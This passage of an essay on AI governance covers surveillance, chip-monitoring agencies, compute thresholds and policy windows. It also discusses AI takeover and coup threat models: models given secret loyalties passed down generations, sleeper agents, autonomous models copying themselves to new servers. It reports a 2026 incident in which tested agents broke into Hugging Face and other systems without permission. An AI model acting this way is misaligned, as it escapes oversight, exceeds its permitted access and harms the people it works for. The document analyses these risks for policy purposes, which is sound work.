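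That leaves Bostrom's two general remedies, preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would have to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software would monitor the recordings and alert officers who could send police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would have to make states cooperate on the gravest problems even when they had strong reasons to defect, and deal with any state that refused to police its own citizens.

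Neither remedy would be quick to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore discusses building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of people and equipment in biology laboratories.

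The type of vulnerability AI creates determines how intrusive the safeguards must be. Bostrom classes a race to superintelligence as Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Only a handful of companies and states face that choice, so restraining them requires inspecting data centres but not making everyone wear a camera. But if better algorithms eventually let people train dangerous models at home, AI would become a Type 1 problem and *a* would rise steeply. Someone who fears a surveillance state therefore has a reason to support early restraint on large developers.

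### Strong states and strong societies

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made a similar-sounding claim about countries in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), arguing that liberty lasts only where state and society are both strong and neither overpowers the other. They call a state in this position a Shackled Leviathan. A Despotic Leviathan dominates its society, an Absent Leviathan hardly governs at all, and a Paper Leviathan looks like a state but has little capacity. To stay in the corridor, state and society must each keep growing to match the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

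*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) plotted the power of state and society in several countries over time. The United States ended inside the corridor, while China left it for state dominance after 1949, as did Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ended with low scores for both state and society. These results largely match the book's labels, but this is weak confirmation because the models' training data probably included discussions of the book.

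A state can be very powerful and still safe if its courts, legislature, press and voters are powerful too, so staying in the corridor doesn't require limiting control to a moderate amount. Applied to AI, this means that *b* isn't fixed, and that governments could widen the corridor by strengthening the institutions that oversee those who control AI.

The analogy fails in several ways. A country that leaves the corridor may ruin its own citizens' lives, but the rest of the world carries on and the country may later return, whereas a failure with advanced AI could be global and permanent. An international AI agency would also have no world electorate or world press to counterbalance it. AI might become a third power that neither state nor society controls. Most seriously, society's strength has always depended partly on rulers needing people, and AI could end that need.

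### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes what could happen once AI can do these people's jobs. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier:

- AI workforces could be openly loyal to one leader.
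- AI systems could have secret loyalties.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

A chief executive might replace human researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would then pass this loyalty to the next, until an army bought drones or robots that answered to the executive.

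A head of state might not need secrecy, because an army could train its robots to obey the commander-in-chief without deciding what they should do if an order is illegal. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over military systems that others had built. A company with automated factories might secretly build its own army. None of these plots requires control of a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. AI could also help with conventional methods, for instance by finding legal loopholes or identifying opponents to prosecute.

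Most of these scenarios depend on armies or governments giving important jobs to highly capable AI. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But in April 2025 Forethought judged that it would still be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because doing so would take many people. That protection weakens as AI does more of the research.

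A coup could also lead to humanity losing control of AI. Someone might seize power with the help of AI systems that only appeared loyal, and those systems might then take power for themselves. In that case, preventing the coup would prevent both dangers.

### An agency that controls most AI chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose something close to international control of most of the world's AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and enforce limits on training. They concede that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think it carries less risk than the present course.

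The agency could prevent a secret training run that needed thousands of chips and stop companies or states from racing to build superintelligence. It could do much less about chips it had failed to find or about research on better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues want separate restrictions on research.

The agency could abuse its power in more ways if it can run chips as well as stop them. An agency that could only stop them might cut off a rival state or a hostile newspaper, or sell exemptions to its friends. Its inspectors might learn companies' secrets and perhaps what customers do with their models. If it could also run the chips, it could train a model that nobody else had, which would give its leaders the exclusive access that Forethought fears. The first safeguard is therefore to keep the agency from running the chips. Companies and states could keep them, in several countries,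 while the agency had only the right to inspect and halt them. This would weaken prevention very little.

Shared control also helps, but its effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose each decision-maker has a 10 per cent chance of backing an abuse of power and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to act against a real danger, and their failings are independent.

| Who must agree | Chance of an abuse | Chance of failing to stop a real danger |
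|---|---|---|
| One director | 10% | 10% |
| Both members of a two-member council | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five members | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Two vetoes make abuse rarer but paralysis more common, while a majority of five does better on both counts. But the numbers are this good only if the members are independent. Five members who take orders from two superpowers are in effect two members, and if all five rely on the same AI adviser, a hidden loyalty in that adviser could corrupt them all. Scher and colleagues prefer a small executive council, at first only the United States and China, because fewer parties can change the rules faster. That helps when technology moves quickly, but it gives up some protection against abuse and deadlock. One compromise would be to let any two members suspend a suspicious training run for a week, while requiring four of the five to approve anything above the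 normal limit.

An agency that inspects AI projects also has to be inspected. For AI projects, Forethought recommends auditors with full access to models, training data and code, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by legislatures and courts as well as the executive. An AI agency could face the same scrutiny without losing control over others, except that more people would see sensitive information. Bostrom suggests limiting this exposure with a system that needs permission from several independent parties and reveals only what each decision requires. For example, an inspector might learn how large a training run was without seeing the data. The audits would work less well if the agency had much better AI than its auditors, since they might not recognise a sophisticated secret loyalty in the agency's AI.

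An expiry date could keep an agency's authority from outlasting its purpose, but if the limits on training also lapsed on a known date, companies and states could stockpile chips and prepare to race as soon as they did. It would be safer to put the date on the agency's emergency powers, such as the right to seize equipment, and leave the basic limits in force until outside bodies agreed to lift them. To stop the agency from ignoring the date, courts, funders and national police would have to be able to withdraw their cooperation, but this might not work if the agency could rely on its own AI workforce instead.

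Centralisation itself is harder to fix. Forethought advises against merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because no rival would have the skill to audit the project and the whole government might depend on its systems. It accepts that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models from theft. Military capabilities could still be shared among several government bodies but not with the public, which would make a coup harder and help terrorists very little. The plan *AI 2040* would similarly spread compute among several developers.

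### Whether tyranny can be undone

Scher and colleagues consider loss of control a worse danger than concentrated power. They argue that humanity would probably survive extreme concentrations of power, war, or misuse of AI, whereas an AI takeover would be irreversible and would plausibly lead to extinction. If so, it is better to risk too much control than too little, since dictatorships have fallen before.

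AI could make tyranny permanent. Past regimes fell when soldiers refused to shoot, workers went on strike or rulers died. Forethought points out that AI could replace the soldiers and workers, and even a coup's own supporters, and could keep pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future. If a coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, the new regime might come to dominate other countries. Bostrom similarly worries that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system.

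The importance of this reply depends on how likely a tyranny is to be permanent. Suppose a control regime lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but raises the risk of tyranny by 10, and that extinction counts as a loss of 100, permanent tyranny as 80 and temporary tyranny as 5. If a tyranny has a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, the regime prevents an expected loss of 5 and causes an expected loss of 1.25. If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected loss it causes rises to 7.25, and the regime does more harm than good. The harm and the benefit are equal at 60 per cent. That threshold is lower for anyone who thinks permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction.

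The calculation assumes that more control means more risk of tyranny, which Scher and colleagues deny. They think the present race is more likely to lead to dictatorship, because somebody may win it. A halt that held would also stop anyone from building the AI that could make a dictatorship permanent. The argument about tyranny is therefore strongest against a central project that keeps developing AI, and weaker against an agency that only stops others. But such an agency would know where the chips were and might have the power to seize them. If its leaders secretly trained an AI of their own, they could make permanent a tyranny that people might otherwise have overthrown.

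## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Premises 3 and 4 of the narrow-path argument are that workable policies are disappearing and that their loss is hard to reverse. In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), Barnett examines both premises for one kind of policy, restraint on AI development.

On Barnett's definition, governments keep the option of restraint if they could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to believe that further frontier development was unacceptably risky. Barnett's standard for "sufficient" comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to monitor chips and limit training and research. Under that agreement, states would have to check one another's compliance, but people could keep using existing models. Barnett acknowledges that a government willing to accept less assurance, for example by making companies liable for harm, has much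 less need to know where the chips are. So this window could close while weaker policies stay available.

The regime is meant to prevent "catastrophically dangerous" models, which are those that could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to develop another model that could, or could be modified to do either. This definition is broad enough that companies may already have built such a model, if AI's part in the recent acceleration at Anthropic counts as "substantial" help. Barnett assumes that existing models don't meet the definition, and elsewhere uses a stricter test, whether a model can automate enough AI research to lead to a directly dangerous successor. The stricter test fits the rest of the argument better.

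### Fifteen pathways in four groups

Barnett lists fifteen ways of losing the option and sorts them into four groups.

Governments must know where AI chips are before they can monitor them. This is difficult because smuggling leaves few records, states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban, and armies may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Even an honest state would have trouble convincing its rivals that it has no hidden chips. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide their equipment and memory. Even after governments have found the chips, monitoring might fail, or rivals might suspect that it could. Governments could then demand to see every computing job in full, or have the chips switched off while inspectors watched. Switching them off would work, but it would also end the everyday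 use of AI that makes the regime bearable.

Compute thresholds can stop working for several reasons. Better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Distributed training spreads one large training run over many small sites. A new kind of AI might need far less compute, and developers can already make some models more capable by letting them run for longer on each problem. Restrictions on research could slow these developments, but governments would have to enforce them, perhaps by interviewing researchers about their work. Barnett notes that few people can advance frontier AI research, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. That safeguard would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

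The third group covers dangerous models that someone has already developed, released or allowed to run on their own. An autonomous model might obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

The last group of causes is political. Economies may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, and states may refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. A war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy about AI impossible.

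| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subverted chip monitoring | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | None |
| Thresholds | None | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer running |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of autonomous models |
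| Politics | Company influence; refused inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | None |

The ratings are one author's judgements, and some are debatable. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The milder rating has some support because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, but better algorithms make old chips more useful.

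Barnett also maps how one pathway leads to another, which makes the individual ratings less reassuring. Of the other fourteen pathways, eight can directly cause the development of a dangerous model. One of these is a refusal of inspections, which counts as reversible. But if a state turns inspectors away for two years and then relents, any dangerous model that a laboratory trained in the meantime still exists. Refusal can also make research restrictions fail, which lets algorithms improve and makes small hidden clusters more useful. A dangerous model that can do AI research then makes the restrictions even harder to enforce. So an obstacle that governments can remove at any time may do permanent damage while it lasts, and premise 4 depends as much on the length of the delay as on the type of obstacle.

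### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip delivers about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. A run of that size would occupy roughly 40,000 H100s for a year. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and 16 H100s have enough memory to hold that. The chips for one such training run could therefore run about 2,500 copies of a model that size, each in a different place. A government that wants to restrain training has to find a few very large buildings, but to restrain inference it may have to find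 every server room.

Deleting a model doesn't solve this, because no search can prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves further copies along the way. Outsiders might have stolen the weights before surveillance began, and the developer could have taken a copy far more easily than any thief. Even a developer that sincerely deleted a model could not prove to a rival state that it had done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

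A government can still restrain inference when one company hosts the model. When the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. The paper also says that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself, and nobody could have carried it out if thousands of people had downloaded them.

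Barnett adds that the sharp line between training and inference is a feature of how AI is currently built. If running a model for longer could make it dangerously capable, limits on training would not be enough, although these runs might still need clusters large enough for governments to monitor.

### How long a threshold lasts

Let *D* be the training compute, in FLOP, that a dangerous model would need today, and *T* the legal threshold. Suppose algorithmic progress divides the requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years the model needs *D*/*gᵗ*, and the threshold fails when this has fallen to *T*. Solving for *t* gives

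*t* = ln(*D*/*T*) / ln(*g*)

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The table adds a lower estimate of 1.6 and shows two safety margins.

| Yearly efficiency gain, *g* | Years until failure if *D*/*T* = 1,000 | Years until failure if *D*/*T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Lowering the threshold adds little time. Cutting *T* to a tenth adds about two years at *g* = 3, one year at *g* = 10 and less than seven months at *g* = 60. Slowing research adds more. With a margin of 1,000, reducing *g* from 10 to 3 makes the threshold last 6.3 years instead of 3. To make it last that long at *g* = 10 by lowering the threshold alone, governments would need a margin of about two million, which would outlaw a great deal of harmless AI. Barnett therefore thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to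 include some limits on research.

The formula leaves out two things that would shorten the time. If developers could start from an existing model instead of training the dangerous one from scratch, only the extra training would count towards *D*. The formula also treats *T* as a limit on what people can do in secret, but a rule that exempts clusters below a certain number of chips allows more compute each year as chips improve.

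### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Whether a threshold lasts two years or six depends mostly on *g*, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. They range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The paper's best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. With a margin of 1,000, a threshold would last ten years at the low end of that interval and less than two at the high end.

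Some of the spread is noise. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One common method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. With only a handful of points, this can give absurd estimates such as 30,000 times a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model, which may assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that correcting this assumption could make estimated growth up to nine times slower.

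The estimated contribution of better algorithms also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Early models could reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. But early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains.

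Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Two other estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) are similar, at about 3 and 4 times a year. The figure of 60 is the top of the 16-to-60 range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measured how quickly later developers could match a level already reached. It covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. One commenter on the MIRI piece thought its range was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but also thought 3 was too low for catching up.

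At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates gains of about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. This estimate leaves out better data, which may be the largest source of progress. Developers can generate training data with a stronger model, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, according to Epoch AI.

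The high estimates are relevant when a government wants to stop a known capability from spreading, because latecomers will use every shortcut, including distillation. But the threshold is supposed to prevent a dangerous model that nobody has built yet, so its developers would have no existing model with the same capability to distil. The catch-up rate therefore probably overstates how fast the first such model would become feasible.

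Some efficiency gains also appear only at large scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much measured progress comes from running such designs on more compute, a ban on larger runs would slow the progress that threatens the ban. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below frontier scale, but it is a reason to doubt that *g* would stay at 10 or 60 under an enforced halt. A threshold set today without limits on research would not slow progress in this way.

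### Where the chips are

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This concentration makes government control of AI look more feasible than warnings of a closing window might suggest.

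Barnett replies that absolute numbers matter more than shares, since someone planning a secret training run needs enough chips, not a large percentage of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which implies that it rose about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Although the share outside the five companies fell from 37 to 29 per cent over that period, the amount outside them grew about sixfold.

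Much of the compute outside the five sits in ordinary commercial data centres, some of it with well-known AI companies, so it isn't necessarily hard to find. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no complete breakdown and assigns a significant minority of compute to "Other" customers. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count, and recommends requiring sellers to check who their customers are.

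Smuggling is the clearest evidence of lost control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. By the arithmetic above, it is more than sixteen times the number of chips needed to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year.

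The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists allege were smuggled, and scales up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The calculations' medians were 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and nobody knows whether the authorities and press detect 10 per cent of smuggling or 80 per cent.

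In the case that dominates the public record, the US Justice Department alleges that a front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The main defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Another case Fortune covered involved only 400 older Nvidia chips.

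These chips are missing from American records, but an international agreement could still reach them. Selling them is legal within China, so the Chinese government could probably trace many of them if it joined. Convincing Washington that it had found them all would be harder. Epoch AI notes that smuggling may since have fallen because of looser export rules and the disruption of several large operations. Looser rules would also send more chips to China legally, which Barnett counts as proliferation too, though legal sales leave records.

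### Small clusters and public weights

Distributed training would make scattered chips far more useful. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place exchange results almost continuously. Newer methods let separate clusters work mostly on their own and combine their results occasionally. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on these methods. One example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet by participants who didn't have to trust one another.

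Secretly training a frontier model across many small sites would still be difficult. Suppose governments left clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need 2,500 such clusters working for a year, even if spreading the work out lost no efficiency, and somebody would probably notice. But if algorithms improved tenfold a year, the same result would need only 25 clusters two years later, which would be much easier to hide. Distributed training looks manageable on its own but could become a serious problem if algorithms improve quickly. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters or having intelligence agencies look for illicit runs. Barnett expects monitoring to become more difficult and intrusive as the permitted size shrinks.

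The lag between the best closed AI models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, indicates how long a capability stays with the companies that first reach it. Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026 on a general index of capability. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the best open model for cyber tasks at the time of testing, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3's lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. The tests differ, so the figures don't show whether the gap is still narrowing. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable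 at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

If the lag holds, a government that learned of a dangerous closed model on the day of its release would have about half a year before anyone could download something similar. That is much less time than the EU needed to pass its AI Act. However, a state could forbid developers from publishing weights much faster than it could build a system for monitoring chips. The United States currently makes little use of that option. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House review covers certain closed frontier models but not open ones.

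The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that small, cheap models will quickly match today's frontier models. If a dangerous model escaped, people could run more copies of it on the same hardware each year, which strengthens the case for stopping such a model before anyone trains it. The growth in capacity is weaker evidence that governments are losing control now, because much of the new capacity is in data centres that they could inspect.

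### Early warning from the leading companies

One objection accepts that efficiency improves quickly but denies that this leaves governments without warning of dangerous capabilities. The best-funded developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they have far more chips to run them on. They should therefore reach any dangerous capability first, and a government that watches a handful of companies will know about it in advance.

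Spending patterns support the first step. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew about threefold. Anthropic's spending on compute is also rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. The five best-resourced laboratories probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their share could still grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

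The formula for thresholds also gives the delay before a follower can match the leader. For a follower with one hundredth of the leader's compute, the delay is ln(100)/ln(*g*), or 4.2 years at *g* = 3, two years at *g* = 10 and 1.1 years at *g* = 60. Open-weight models lag by only four to seven months, presumably because the companies behind them have more than a hundredth of the leaders' compute and can learn from the leaders' results. There would therefore be some warning, with more time before individuals or small groups caught up than before rival companies did.

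The warning could come too late, because a leader can only prove that a capability is possible by building a model that has it, and Barnett thinks developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. Governments would have to react to weaker models that showed signs of what was coming. They would also have to know about those models, which companies may use internally for months before releasing them.

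Second, the leading projects give early warning only while they keep advancing. If a halt stopped them at the threshold, a hidden project could be the first to find out what the next model can do. The objection is therefore a good one against the claim that governments must act immediately, but a weaker one against the claim that restraint gets harder to sustain once in place.

### Political obstacles can reverse

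Barnett rates three of the five political pathways as reversible, so critics could argue that governments may regain the ability to restrain AI. Governments have accepted intrusive checks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Companies that look too powerful to regulate may soon lose their influence, and public enthusiasm for AI could fade if it destroys jobs. A warning event might also change minds quickly.

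Political positions can change, which undermines any argument that restraint is impossible because nobody would agree to it today. This is a weaker objection to Barnett's argument, which rests mainly on technical losses that continue while politicians wait. If the margin shrinks tenfold each year (*g* = 10), a three-year delay uses up a thousandfold margin. A government can also turn against an agreement it once supported and leave it.

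A similar objection applies to the technical ratings, because governments may be able to compensate for developments they can't undo. They can lower the threshold if algorithms improve and monitor smaller clusters if distributed training improves. Barnett accepts this and separates losses that make restraint harder from those that could make it infeasible. Most of the trends measured so far belong to the first kind. Smuggled chips and short open-weight lags make restraint harder and more intrusive, but the data from 2025 and 2026 don't show that it has become impossible. The strict version of premise 3, in which governments lose the option altogether, depends on events that may or may not happen soon, such as the development of a dangerous model that fits on a few chips.

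### A point of no return that nobody can measure

Barnett gives several unknowns as a reason for acting early, including how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, and how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. A sceptic can object that, with so much unknown, no outcome seems to count against the claim that the window is closing. If the option of restraint still exists in 2030, believers can say that the window is still closing, and if governments fail to agree on restraint, believers can say that it closed without anyone noticing.

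People who accept every published figure about chips can still disagree about whether the stock of smuggled chips is an emergency, because much depends on the unknown quantity *D*. On the median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China could deliver about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at today's efficiency. If a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4, the chips could train it in about seven months. If it needs 5 × 10²⁹, they would take 60 years. With *g* = 10, it would be about 1.8 years before the chips could train the larger model in a single year, but with *g* = 1.6 it would be almost nine.

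Parts of the claim are still testable, and its defenders could say in advance which results would count against it. Researchers can measure whether efficiency at a fixed scale improves by closer to 1.6 times or 10 times a year, and whether groups without a large data centre manage to train models close to the frontier. Governments can compare the number of chips they know of with the number that factories have made. If the unexplained difference shrank and distributed training stayed years behind, the window would be opening in those respects, whatever the value of *D*. A shrinking difference would be especially strong evidence, because Barnett thinks hardware is where governments can still do most to keep their options.

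## When political agreement becomes possible

A policy window needs political will as well as technical means, and the two may not come at the same time. A government could know where every AI chip is and still do nothing. Restraint is technically easiest while frontier training takes enormous data centres, but few voters or legislators will accept the sacrifices it requires before they have seen much harm. By the time they have, better algorithms and wider distribution of chips may have made restraint unworkable.

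### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer early, but little can be known about its effects until it is in wide use. By then people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Around 1900, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but it had no obvious reason to. Sixty years later the reasons were plain, but people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

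The dilemma only partly fits AI. Researchers have warned for decades that people might lose control of advanced AI, so this danger, unlike smog, was foreseen. But informed people disagree about its size, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. Research could narrow that disagreement before much harm occurs, which makes the dilemma less severe. The half about entrenchment fits better, since economies may soon depend on AI.

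The political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some proposals and ignore others. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon concluded that a window opens when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a proposal ready, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. A person who has promoted the proposal for years often attaches it to whatever problem has just caught officials' attention.

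American drug law is an example. A bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Congress passed the bill about eight months later, with a new requirement that manufacturers show that a drug was safe before selling it.

Kingdon also found that windows close quickly. The event that opened one fades from memory, sympathetic officials change jobs, or people feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.

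For AI, the timing has to satisfy a simple condition:

wait for political will + time to pass and apply a law < time the technical means last

A compute threshold with a thousandfold safety margin would last three years if efficiency improved tenfold each year. If political will arrived after two years and legislation took another three, as the EU's AI Act did, the law would come two years too late. A bill drafted in advance and passed in eight months would arrive with about four months to spare.

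### Between AGI and superintelligence

An open policy window can also be dangerous. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that the greatest danger lies between disruptive AGI and superintelligence. Leicht uses AGI to mean AI that does essentially human-level economic work at scale, and superintelligence to mean AI that is superhuman at long-term planning, research and innovation. Leicht assumes that several years separate the two, because businesses adopt AGI slowly, data centres take time to build and superintelligence may need technical breakthroughs.

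During those years, AI would dominate politics, and governments would consider drastic measures that they dismiss today. Some of these would be prudent and others disastrous. For example, hastily nationalising AI companies could leave power permanently concentrated in a few hands.

Leicht expects AGI to damage governments' judgement just when they need it most. AI agents could replace much of the white-collar workforce, including wealthy people with political influence, and the anger of those displaced could lead to crude crackdowns on AI or unsustainable welfare schemes. Countries without access to frontier AI could fall behind economically, and some might attack a rival before AI made it too strong. Officials who already struggle to follow the technology would understand less and less of it.

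Leicht therefore advises leaving detailed policies for superintelligence until later. Nobody yet knows enough about the systems or the governments that will have to deal with them, and Leicht thinks past proposals invited misinterpretation and mostly proved inapplicable. Leicht would rather people prepare for job losses, widen international access to frontier AI and help governments understand the technology.

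Kingdon's account supports a different conclusion. If officials under pressure turn to whatever proposal is ready, people who have prepared nothing specific leave the choice to those who have. The disagreement matters less for measures that need no detailed theory of superintelligence, such as tracking chips or training inspectors. Leicht even gives a reason to start on these measures, warning that a shock may come too late to give states the capacity to act.

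The recommendation on access is harder to combine with restraint. Leicht thinks countries with access to frontier AI will feel less threatened by it, and one suggested way to provide that access is to build competitive open-source products. But nobody could withdraw one of those products if it turned out to be dangerous.

Leicht's argument also depends on how long the gap lasts, and excludes a rapid intelligence explosion. If AI automates AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the gap could last only months. Governments that had put off the detailed work until AGI arrived would then have hardly any time to do it.

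### The 2026 break-in and the calls to slow down

The second half of 2026 is a useful test case because governments had to respond to something close to a warning event. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic also reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident.

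Public alarm came about two months after the break-in. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) dates it to the second week of September, when an Anthropic employee resigned and publicly warned of catastrophe. This fits Kingdon's view that an event doesn't become a political problem until somebody persuades others to see it as one.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an immediate slowdown in AI development through outside evaluators, government rules and international coordination. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk endorsed the call. But Altman said in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that "pacing" did not mean stopping, and Mark Zuckerberg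 of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

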